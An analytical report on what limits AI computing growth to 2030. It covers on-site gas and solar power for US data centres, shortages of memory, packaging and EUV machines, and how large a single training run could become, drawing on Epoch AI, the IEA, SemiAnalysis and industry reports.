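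These figures cover different sets of plants. GEM and BloombergNEF list proposals, including projects that developers have only announced and may never start. The IEA's range is a forecast of what will be running in 2030. Its own list of on-site projects is much shorter, at 47 GW in Kauf's slides from June 2026. Part of that gap is due to timing, because GEM's count nearly doubled in the first half of the year. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) applies a stricter test, counting only binding orders for on-site equipment.

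| Count | GW | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 189 | US gas plants planned for data centres, from announced to under construction |
| BloombergNEF | 165 | US gas plants proposed alongside data centres |
| Cleanview | 97 | On-site generation planned at about 60 US data centres, into the early 2030s |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 75 | Binding equipment orders |
| Kauf | 47 | The IEA's list of US on-site gas projects |
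| IEA | 15–27 | Forecast of on-site gas in 2030, mostly in the US |
| Cleanview | 2 | US on-site generation running in August 2026 |

The IEA's satellite images show land clearing or construction at about a fifth of the American on-site power projects it tracks. If the same share holds for capacity, work has begun on about 9 GW of the projects' 47 GW. Developers would have to start more projects soon to reach even 15 GW, which is feasible because engines can be running within two or three years.

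With 75 GW of binding orders, the IEA's forecast may now be too low. Some of those machines could arrive after 2030 or sit unused for lack of a permit. Even if all of them were running by then, they would meet only 44–58 GW of demand because of overbuilding. Engines make up 45 GW of GEM's 189 GW, and these plants have the best chance of starting on time. Under the IEA's forecast, on-site gas would equal 13–23% of the 120 GW of data-centre capacity it expects the world to add by 2030, so most new sites would still depend on the grid.

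### When dearer power is the better deal

Newkirk and colleagues put a price on waiting. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with an invented site. In the study, a server with eight H100 chips draws 7.3 kilowatts on average, so with cooling each chip uses about one kilowatt, and an hour of its work takes about one kilowatt-hour. Suppose the site will close in twelve years. It can have grid power at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour after three years, or solar power at $0.30 after two. If a chip-hour is worth $2.40, the site loses $2.40 for every kilowatt-hour it could have used while waiting. Spreading that loss over the years of operation gives

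*grid: $0.10 + ($2.40 × 3 ÷ 9) = $0.90 per kilowatt-hour*

*solar: $0.30 + ($2.40 × 2 ÷ 10) = $0.78 per kilowatt-hour.*

Solar power costs three times as much but wins because it arrives a year sooner. The result depends on the value of a chip-hour:

| Value of a chip-hour | Adjusted cost of grid power | Adjusted cost of solar power |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.43 | $0.50 |
| $1.50 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
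| $2.40 | $0.90 | $0.78 |
| $4.00 | $1.43 | $1.10 |

The study applies this speed-adjusted cost of energy to 4,317 locations across the continental United States. For each location, it adds the value of the lost chip time to the cost of building and running the power supply, then divides the total by the energy delivered. It discounts future amounts by 7% a year. The modelled data centre has 100,000 H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 MW, and on-site systems must meet its full demand in 99% of hours.

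Newkirk and colleagues compare four designs. Two use solar panels and batteries. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, but the first design converts the power to alternating current to carry it around the site, then converts it back. The second uses direct current throughout, which avoids some losses and the cost of the converters. The third design burns gas in turbines, with diesel generators as backup, and the fourth buys power from the grid.

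In the model, solar takes two years and a grid connection takes 2.5 to 5, depending on the region. Gas takes four years because the turbine arrives after 36 months, and 30% of the 40-month construction work, or 12 months, has to be done after that.

Before counting the cost of delays, the grid is usually the cheapest source of power, and gas is cheaper than solar in most places at large sites. Using direct current lowers the cost of solar power by 18% on average. In West Texas, for example, solar power costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour with direct current and $0.33 with alternating current. Once the study counts chip time lost to delays at $2.40 an hour, direct-current solar becomes the cheapest option in 85% of locations. The grid is cheapest in the other 15%, such as Maine, East Texas and Georgia, and gas is cheapest almost nowhere. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar is cheapest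 in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

The $2.40 is a rental price for H100 chips from May 2025. The paper treats it as a minimum, since a company that gets less than that from its own chips could rent them out instead. But the median break-even value between solar and the grid is $1.61, so at $1.61 solar would beat the grid in only half of the locations.

There are good reasons to use a lower value than $2.40. A company that expects a delay can buy its chips later, so it loses only the rent minus the cost of the chips. Epoch AI's estimate of $5.2 billion a year for a gigawatt's servers and networks is about $0.63 per chip-hour, which leaves $1.77. Pandey and colleagues put an AI cloud's revenue at $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year, or $1.20–1.80 per chip-hour before that deduction. The 85% result therefore fits a developer of leading models better than a company that rents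 out chips, because early computing may be worth far more to the developer than the rent.

Land is a greater obstacle than its price suggests. Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels and find the cost negligible, but they assume that developers can acquire land without delay. Scaling up the Californian design to a gigawatt would take about 28,500 acres, roughly twice the area of Manhattan, and in the invented example a five-month delay would eliminate solar's advantage. Weather also affects the cost of solar power. A site in Colorado and one in northern California get almost the same sunshine over a year, but solar power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and $0.61 at the Californian one, where fog makes the worst five days much darker.

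The biggest gap in the comparison is that it only considers gas plants with turbines, not piston engines. Piston engines can be in place about as soon as a solar farm, and they need far less land. An engine plant that started at the same time as a solar farm would be the better choice wherever its power was cheaper, which may be why developers are ordering so many engines.

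## Will chips run short before electricity does?

In 2026, a shortage of memory chips probably limited the world's AI computing more than electricity did, even though many individual sites were waiting for power. That could reverse when new memory factories open in 2027 and 2028. Some analysts expect the next shortage to be in chipmaking again, this time of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

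### From wafer to server

AI processors are made on wafers, discs of silicon 12 inches across. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced processors. It builds circuits on each wafer in layers, then cuts the wafer into dozens of usable dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. The industry calls these logic dies, to distinguish them from memory. Labels such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" name successive generations of the manufacturing process.

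Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of printing, about 20 of which need EUV light (Patel, in *Dylan Patel*). In each round, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light through a mask, a stencil of the circuit.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, to make room for many more connections. By Patel's figures, one stack of the newest type sends the processor about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same stretch of the processor's edge would send 64–128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. But a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many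 bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM.

TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory stacks through advanced packaging, setting them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because they can ruin the logic and memory already attached. Server makers mount the finished units on boards and assemble the racks. Some chips still don't work after installation. Patel says operators have to pull out about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, sometimes just to plug them back in and sometimes to return them.

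### How much of the world's output does AI use?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component goes to the four leading American AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD). It compares supply with use each quarter.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's accounts. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, which is about 400,000 wafers at an estimated $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis's own estimate of TSMC's shipments is close to that, at 385,000. TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, so Epoch puts world output at about 445,000. Epoch bases its packaging estimate on industry reports of monthly capacity, and its HBM estimate on one supplier's revenue divided by its market share.

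To estimate how many components each chip designer uses, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips sold by the components in each, with an allowance for faulty parts and unsold stock. It then shifts the result back in time, because factories use the components weeks before the chip is sold. Epoch assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before. A quarter has 13 weeks, so 10/13 of the logic (77%) counts towards the quarter before the sale. For memory and packaging, the share is two-thirds. Without this shift, the method would understate how much a fast-growing designer uses, because it would miss the components already going into next quarter's larger batch.

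| Component | World output in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3 and 5 nm) | About 3.8 million wafers | 11–12% |
| HBM | About $35 billion | Over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | About 600,000 wafers | Over 90%, easing to 80–85% |

The ranges reflect two versions of the analysis. The version that puts both HBM and packaging above 90% assumes a 16-week lag for logic (Epoch AI). The annual shares are fairly reliable, but the quarterly shares are less so. The remainder includes chips for designers outside the four, stockpiles and errors in the model, so it is not necessarily spare capacity (Epoch AI).

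HBM and advanced packaging have few uses outside AI, so AI designers would take nearly all of them even in a glut, and a high share does not by itself prove a shortage. The shares do show where extra supply could come from. AI designers can get more logic chips by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they can get more HBM only if the memory companies make more.

Epoch's quarterly estimates end with 2025. AI's share of the newest logic chips has probably risen since, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nm. In a forecast quoted in Patel's interview, SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia alone to have more than 70% of 3 nm capacity by 2027.

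### How the shortage moved from packaging to memory

Packaging was the component in shortest supply in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. That capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and industry forecasts for the end of 2026 were 90,000–110,000 (Epoch AI).

The supply of HBM tightened as the packaging shortage eased. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM went to buyers outside the four designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before new American export controls. The controls then closed most of that market, but American demand grew by more than enough to replace it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the H200, and Google's newest chips also need more. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were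 using nearly all the HBM in the world.

The four designers' component costs rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase to HBM. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components. Customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines in them.

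The memory companies lost money in 2023 after their last boom ended, so they stopped starting new factories. Patel says they waited until prices had clearly risen before they began again, and a factory takes about two years to build. He therefore expects little new space for equipment before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought an older chip factory in Taiwan, and its rivals are increasing output at existing sites.

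Some of the memory AI needs can be diverted from consumer devices, which still used more than half of the world's supply in early 2026. Patel projected that smartphone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027 as memory prices rose. The biggest cuts would be in cheap phones, which contain little memory, so halving phone sales would free much less than half of the memory used in phones. HBM also takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte of HBM replaces three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory.

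### How long will memory stay short?

SK Hynix gave the longest forecast with its results in October 2026. It expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because leading-edge memory is hard to make and factories take so long to build, according to TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'. Memory crisis could last until 2030* (2026). Other forecasts made during the year were shorter or vaguer:

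| Source | Date (2026) | What is short | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | March | Factory space for memory | Late 2027 or 2028 |
| Epoch AI | May | HBM | Through 2027 |
| ASML's leading-edge customers | October | Their own chips | At least 2028 |
| SK Hynix | October | Memory | Through 2030 |
| IEA | November | Memory, packaging, power equipment | "The coming years" |

The third row comes from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML's customers include TSMC, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC was already short of capacity in late 2025, when, according to Patel, it told Google it could supply perhaps 5–10% more in 2026. The IEA still lists packaging among the bottlenecks, so TSMC's expansion has not ended that shortage everywhere. The agency also says these bottlenecks lower its forecast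 of data centres' electricity use (Asianet Newsable).

SK Hynix has an interest in predicting a shortage, since the prediction supports its prices and shares. Its accounts are stronger evidence, because a manufacturer can only earn profits as large as SK Hynix's when customers cannot buy elsewhere. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion. Operating profit was 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026).

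SK Hynix's contracts support the same conclusion. The company has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years. 聯合新聞網 reports that SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM and HBM capacity through 2029, but also that these agreements cover only a little over half of its output in 2027 and 2028. Both can be true only if "sold" includes less binding orders. The claim that the agreements cover a little over half of output is safer, and it also appears in Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

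A design change could end the shortage sooner. Shares in memory companies fell sharply in October after reports that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would adopt a more compact memory cell, known as 4F² for its area. Today's cells are 6F², so a wafer could in principle hold 50% more of the new ones. Patel says all the memory makers plan this change, followed by DRAM with cells stacked in three dimensions around the end of the decade. Both changes require factories to replace much of their equipment, and production often falls during the switch.

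SK Hynix and Micron expect robots to need a lot of memory later. TechRadar reports Micron's estimate that one humanoid robot could use 200 gigabytes or more. This later demand has little bearing on how many data centres the industry can fill this decade.

### Patel's case that EUV machines come next

Patel accepts that memory and factory space are the main limits in 2026 and 2027. He argues that there will be enough factories by 2028 or 2029, but that the EUV machines inside them will be in short supply instead.

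An EUV machine makes its light by hitting each droplet of tin with a laser three times. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss guide the light through the mask pattern and onto the wafer while the mask and wafer move quickly in opposite directions, aligned to within nanometres. ASML builds the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. Few people know how to make the parts, so production is hard to speed up.

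Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. The calculation then counts passes, each of which exposes one wafer once to EUV light:

*3 nm logic: 55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes*

*5 nm logic and memory: about 0.9 million passes*

*one machine: 75 wafers per hour × 90% running time × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year*

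*machines per gigawatt: 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4*

Patel rounds this to three and a half machines. Factories had 250–300 EUV machines in early 2026, and he expected ASML to add about 70 that year, 80 the next and around 100 a year by 2030. That makes roughly 700 by the end of the decade, so

*700 machines ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW of chips.*

The 200 GW is an annual figure. Three and a half machines make a gigawatt of chips every year they run, so the 70 machines delivered in a single year raise annual output by 20 GW for as long as they last. Patel also treats the figure as annual when he compares it with the goal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. That would be 52 GW a year, or about a quarter of the 200 GW.

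This estimate is also an upper limit, because it assumes that every EUV machine in the world makes AI chips, leaving none for phones or ordinary computers. Machines that arrive in late 2030 would add little to that year's output.

### How solid is the 200 GW?

ASML may expand faster than Patel forecast. In March, Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would take ASML only to a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. In July, ASML (2026) planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, from about 65 machines a year to about 85, and was considering another 30% for 2028. The second increase would bring capacity to about 110, two years ahead of Patel's timetable.

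Faster assembly makes this possible. ASML used to need about 22 weeks to build a machine and wants to cut that to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The same clean rooms could then produce about 40% more machines, if the suppliers keep up. The expansion also allows for Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk is building in Texas (Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*).

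In October, ASML said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to exceed the second 30%, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026).

The table applies Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt to ASML's plans. It starts from 275 machines, the middle of his range, and assumes that production stays at 110 a year after 2028. The last column is based on a hypothetical case in which demand for AI chips starts at 25 GW in 2026 and doubles every year.

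| End of year | EUV machines | Most chips they could make (GW a year) | Imagined demand (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 97 | 25 |
| 2027 | 425 | 121 | 50 |
| 2028 | 535 | 153 | 100 |
| 2029 | 645 | 184 | 200 |
| 2030 | 755 | 216 | 400 |

If demand doubles every year, it passes the ceiling in 2029, or in 2028 if half the machines keep making chips for phones and computers. Patel's dates therefore still hold under that assumption. A larger expansion at ASML would change them only slightly, because most of the machines running in 2030 will have been delivered earlier. If ASML kept growing by 30% a year to the end of the decade, the 2030 ceiling would be around 245 GW instead of 216 GW.

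The speed of the machines matters more. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour, but Tom's Hardware gives a rating of 230 for ASML's current model and 260 for one due in early 2027. At 230 an hour, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could make more than 600 GW of chips a year. Real output must be lower, since many installed machines are older and slower, and the finest patterns probably need longer exposures than the rating assumes. But Patel doesn't explain the 75, and an error there would change the estimated limit on chip production by more than anything ASML has announced. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in factories.

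Patel's wafer count may also be too high. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 400,000 logic wafers in 2025. The AI chips sold that year would draw roughly 12–16 GW. That is 25,000–33,000 wafers per gigawatt, about half of Patel's 61,000. Some of the difference must arise because Epoch counts only the AI processors, while Patel's figure probably includes the central processors and network chips around them. If the lower count were right for Rubin too, the ceiling would rise to about 280 GW.

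Other obstacles would appear long before 200 GW. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 GW would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, almost eight times what the world made in 2025. At the production rate of late 2025, all the world's 3 nm wafers would be enough for only 32 GW of Rubin chips a year. TSMC and its rivals would have to build many new factories before the number of EUV machines became the main problem.

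### Better chips and the gigawatt ceiling

Computation can keep growing under a limit measured in gigawatts if chips do more computation per watt. If computation per watt keeps growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, as it has at the largest sites, each gigawatt of chips made in 2030 would do 3.8 times as much computation as one made in 2026, and 200 GW of them would match about 770 GW of 2026 chips.

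For a shortage of EUV machines, though, computation per wafer is the better measure. Patel says that AI chips use roughly one watt per square millimetre of silicon, and that raising this to two might improve performance by only 20%. The EUV ceiling would then rise from 200 to 400 GW, but the same wafers would use twice as much electricity to do 1.2 times the work.

Better design can get more out of a wafer without finer printing. Patel says that Blackwell chips run two large open models about 20 times as fast as Hopper chips of the same process generation, when each user receives 100 tokens a second. A Blackwell chip contains two large dies, so the gain per wafer is smaller, perhaps tenfold. He argues from this that reviving old 7 nm factories would help less than people think, because newer systems also move data between chips much faster. But the example also weakens his own case, since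 it suggests that designers can make large gains without more EUV machines.

### Chips made each year against power added each year

Comparing chips with power requires a common unit, here gigawatts of IT power a year. Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million H100e sold through 2025, growing 3.3-fold a year, implies sales of about 14 million in 2025. Those chips would draw 12–16 GW at 0.9–1.2 million H100e per gigawatt. Epoch later found that the total had grown 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. At that rate for all of 2026, the year's sales would be about 32 million H100e, which would draw 27 GW at the efficiency of the newest sites.

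AI's share of the 120 GW of power that the IEA expects by 2030 comes to 22 or 23 GW a year, or 16–19 GW of IT power after subtracting cooling and losses. Patel's estimate is higher. He expected about 20 GW of IT power to open in the United States in 2026 and put the current pace at 20–30 GW a year.

| Quantity | IT power (GW a year) |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold in 2025 | 12–16 |
| AI chips sold in 2026, if growth held | About 27 |
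| AI data centres opening in 2026 (Patel) | 20–30 |
| AI data centres opening each year to 2030 (IEA) | 16–19 |
| EUV ceiling at the end of 2026 | 97 |
| EUV ceiling at the end of 2030 | 216 |

Chips and powered space were therefore roughly in balance in 2026, though these numbers are imprecise. From 2027 on, the IEA's forecast includes too little powered space even for chips produced at the 2026 rate. That would make electricity the tighter limit, but the comparison is partly circular because the IEA lowered its forecast in expectation of a chip shortage. The forecast can't show how much power would be available if chips were plentiful.

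More direct evidence of a chip shortage comes from inside the companies. Patel says that Google fills some of its data centres with Nvidia's processors because it can't get enough of its own, so it had powered space but too few of the chips it preferred. Chip rents have also risen. Some AI developers signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips were already two years old and cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. Those prices show that computing is scarce, but not whether the cause is a shortage of chips or of power.

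Buildings and power also appear to be running late. Patel says that Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all suffered data-centre delays, and that some of these companies supplied less computing than they had promised. All five sites in Epoch's 2025 forecast ran late, and the Texas audit has held up new connections. Tom's Hardware's report on the IEA outlook concludes that grids, not chips, are the bottleneck.

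Chips piling up in warehouses would be stronger evidence that power is the limit, but stockpiles can have other causes. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia was probably holding them until it had permission to sell them in China, not because of a power shortage.

A power delay at one site also reduces the world's total computing power less than a memory shortage does. If a campus in Texas can't open, its owner can often send the chips to Ohio or Malaysia, but a processor without memory can't be used anywhere. This is the main reason to think memory was the tighter limit in 2026, despite the long queues for grid connections.

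Patel expects power to stay the easier problem because buyers have many ways to get it. He counts 16 manufacturers of gas generating equipment, compared with one maker of EUV machines. Data centres can also afford inefficient generators, since doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100-hour only from $1.40 to about $1.50. He also thinks batteries and rarely used power plants could cover the grid's busiest hours and free about 200 GW for US data centres.

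That last figure looks optimistic. Song and colleagues cite an analysis of flexible demand that gives 76 GW, less than half as much, and Patel concedes that the regulation would be difficult. He also expects on-site generation to supply about half of new capacity by the end of the decade, with hundreds of gigawatts available in total, whereas the IEA forecasts 15–27 GW of on-site gas in 2030. Patel also calls labour a "humongous constraint". The Abilene campus had about 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW, so building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000. His solution is to assemble more of each data centre in factories, mainly in Asia.

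The EUV ceiling matters only if he is right about power. The IEA expects 30 GW of new data centres of all types a year. Making the chips for them would occupy about 105 EUV machines, or 14% of those likely to exist in 2030, so memory and electricity would run short long before EUV machines did. EUV machines would become the limit only if builders found power for well over 100 GW of new data centres a year, several times what the IEA expects.

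## How large could a single training run become by 2030?

A single training run could probably use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 400 times as much as the largest known run. It would draw several gigawatts for months, and the developer might have to link data centres hundreds of kilometres apart to get that much power. Developers may not want a run that large, because they have lately found better uses for their extra chips.

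### Power, chips, data and latency

The figure of 2 × 10²⁹ comes from an analysis that Epoch AI published in August 2024. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption at its peak (twofold) or the sequencing of human genomes (3.3-fold). The largest runs then took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of the same growth gives

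*5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP,*

or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The analysis then estimates the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030. One of them is latency, the unavoidable delay in each step of a calculation.

| Constraint | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
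| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. It worked out the power needed from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100 chips that drew 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But chips in 2030 should do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic should double that again, and the run could last three times as long. Those savings multiply to 24, so

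*27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW,*

which Epoch rounds to 6 GW.

American data centres might have 90 GW of capacity in 2030, with 60 GW of it serving ordinary computing. If the largest AI company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 GW. The range of 2–45 GW in the table reflects how uncertain the growth rates are.

The limit set by data is harder to estimate than the limit set by power. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, 30 times as much as the largest known training sets of 2024 and enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could roughly triple the supply. Models can also generate training data for other models, which works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. The estimate in the table excludes this synthetic data.

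### Why more chips cannot always make a run faster

Some steps of a training run have to follow one another. The training data passes through the model in batches, and after each batch the system adjusts the model's parameters. The next batch needs the adjusted model. Within a batch, each layer of the model needs the output of the layer before it. Therefore

*shortest run = number of batches × number of layers × shortest time per layer.*

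A training run with bigger batches needs fewer of them, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch teaches the model very little. GPT-4's batches are thought to have reached 60 million tokens.

Each batch passes through a layer twice, once forwards to produce an answer and once backwards to work out the corrections. Each pass takes four matrix multiplications in a row. On a server with eight chips, one multiplication needs at least 4.5 microseconds to start and finish and another 9.2 for the chips to share their results, so

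*8 × (4.5 + 9.2) ≈ 110 microseconds per layer.*

Epoch AI assumes 120 microseconds per layer and a run of nine months, or about 24 million seconds. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for training efficiently, it needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or 233 million batches. Each batch can take a tenth of a second, enough time for about 850 layers. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the run comes to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

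A model that size would not fit on one server. Messages between servers raise the minimum time per layer to around 400 microseconds and lower the ceiling to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If batches can grow with the model, the ceiling rises again. The final range in the table starts at 15 times the size of the run Epoch forecast for 2030, so latency is unlikely to limit training runs this decade.

It would become a serious obstacle later. A model eight times as large needs eight times as many batches and about twice as many layers, so its shortest possible run is 16 times as long. Engineers can raise the limit by reducing the time per layer. By the same arithmetic, halving that time would allow a run 2.8 times as large in the same nine months. Larger servers reduce it because fewer messages have to travel between servers, and Nvidia's standard rack already links 72 chips instead of the eight in this calculation.

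### Why the forecasts range from 4 to 16 GW

Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors took a simpler approach in 2025, in Epoch AI's study of AI supercomputers. They measured how the largest systems had grown since 2019 and extended the trends. SpaceXAI's first Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and required 300 MW. On trend, the leader in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and require 9 GW. Power had been doubling about every 13 months, and those dates are 63 months apart:

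*300 MW × 2^(63/13) ≈ 8.6 GW.*

Pilz and his co-authors thought the industry could probably find the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses close to 9 GW.

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast the power of a run instead of a site. They started with computation, which grows four- to fivefold a year, and divided by the growth in two things that save power. Chips do up to 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, and runs might get 10–20% longer. With middling values,

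*4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 2.8,*

so power would grow 2.8-fold a year. The power of actual training clusters had grown more slowly, at 2.2-fold. Extending rates between 2.2 and 2.9 gives 4–16 GW in 2030.

| Forecast | Power in 2030 | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 6 GW | What a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need |
| Pilz and co-authors | 9 GW | The largest single site, if past growth continues |
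| Epoch AI and EPRI | 4–16 GW | The largest run, at one site or several |
| Bengio and colleagues | About 10 GW | A run that American power construction could support |

The last row comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. The report concludes that energy will probably not stop training from growing before 2030. It also cites the 4–16 GW range, so it does not independently confirm that range. Nearly all of these numbers depend on Epoch's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

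Much of the spread comes from how long a run can last. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 17 GW if it took 72 days, as Llama's did, but 6 GW if it took three times as long. Epoch AI found that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will probably stop growing at about nine months, around 2027, because beyond that length a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation, so when they stop getting longer, either that growth will slow or clusters will have to grow faster. The top of the 4–16 GW range assumes that clusters grow faster.

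Forecasts of computation differ more than forecasts of power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that models will be trained with 1,000 times as much computation as the leading models of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Bengio and colleagues calculate that fivefold annual growth would multiply training computation by 3,000. Applied to the largest training run of 2025, these increases give 5 × 10²⁹ and 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, both well above the 2024 forecast.

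### The forecasts in late 2026

So far, sites have grown slightly faster than Pilz and his co-authors projected. Their trend gives about 870 MW for November 2026, when Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW. It gives 2.3 GW for the second quarter of 2028, which matches what Microsoft's Wisconsin campus should have by then if it is not delayed again. Reaching 9 GW by June 2030 would then take a fourfold increase in two years. The data-centre developer Crusoe claims that a 1.8 GW site it is building in Wyoming can expand to 10 GW, but that does not show that it has secured the electricity to do so.

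Chip supply is also ahead of the 2024 forecast. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100e. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. Total sales had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025 and may have grown by 32 million in 2026, so they could pass 100 million in 2027. A fifth may be too high, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. At that share, the world would need 130–200 million H100e, which it would have by 2028 if sales kept growing at the same rate. In either case, the developer would have to use all its chips for one run.

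The largest known training run has fallen behind a pace of fourfold growth a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed SpaceXAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from August 2024 would have produced a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, more than twice as large. The list may be out of date, since Epoch also named New Carlisle as the largest data centre after Colossus 2 had overtaken it, and developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training.

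A shortage of hardware cannot explain the gap. If Colossus 2 ran at 30% of its peak speed for 100 days, it would perform

*1.475 million H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP,*

or 15 times as much as Grok 4 took. The capacity for larger runs has existed for some time. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, counted how many models the size of GPT-4 the leading site could train each month, and projected more than 225 for the Wisconsin campus by the end of 2027.

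The largest training run would have to grow 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. That is within the historical range, so the 2024 forecast is still reachable. The thousandfold projection now requires 5.6-fold annual growth, and the 3,000-fold projection requires 7.4-fold. Both look too high unless someone has already trained a much larger model without disclosing it.

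### Why GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5

For years OpenAI used about 100 times as much computation for each new generation of GPT. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for its initial training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains.

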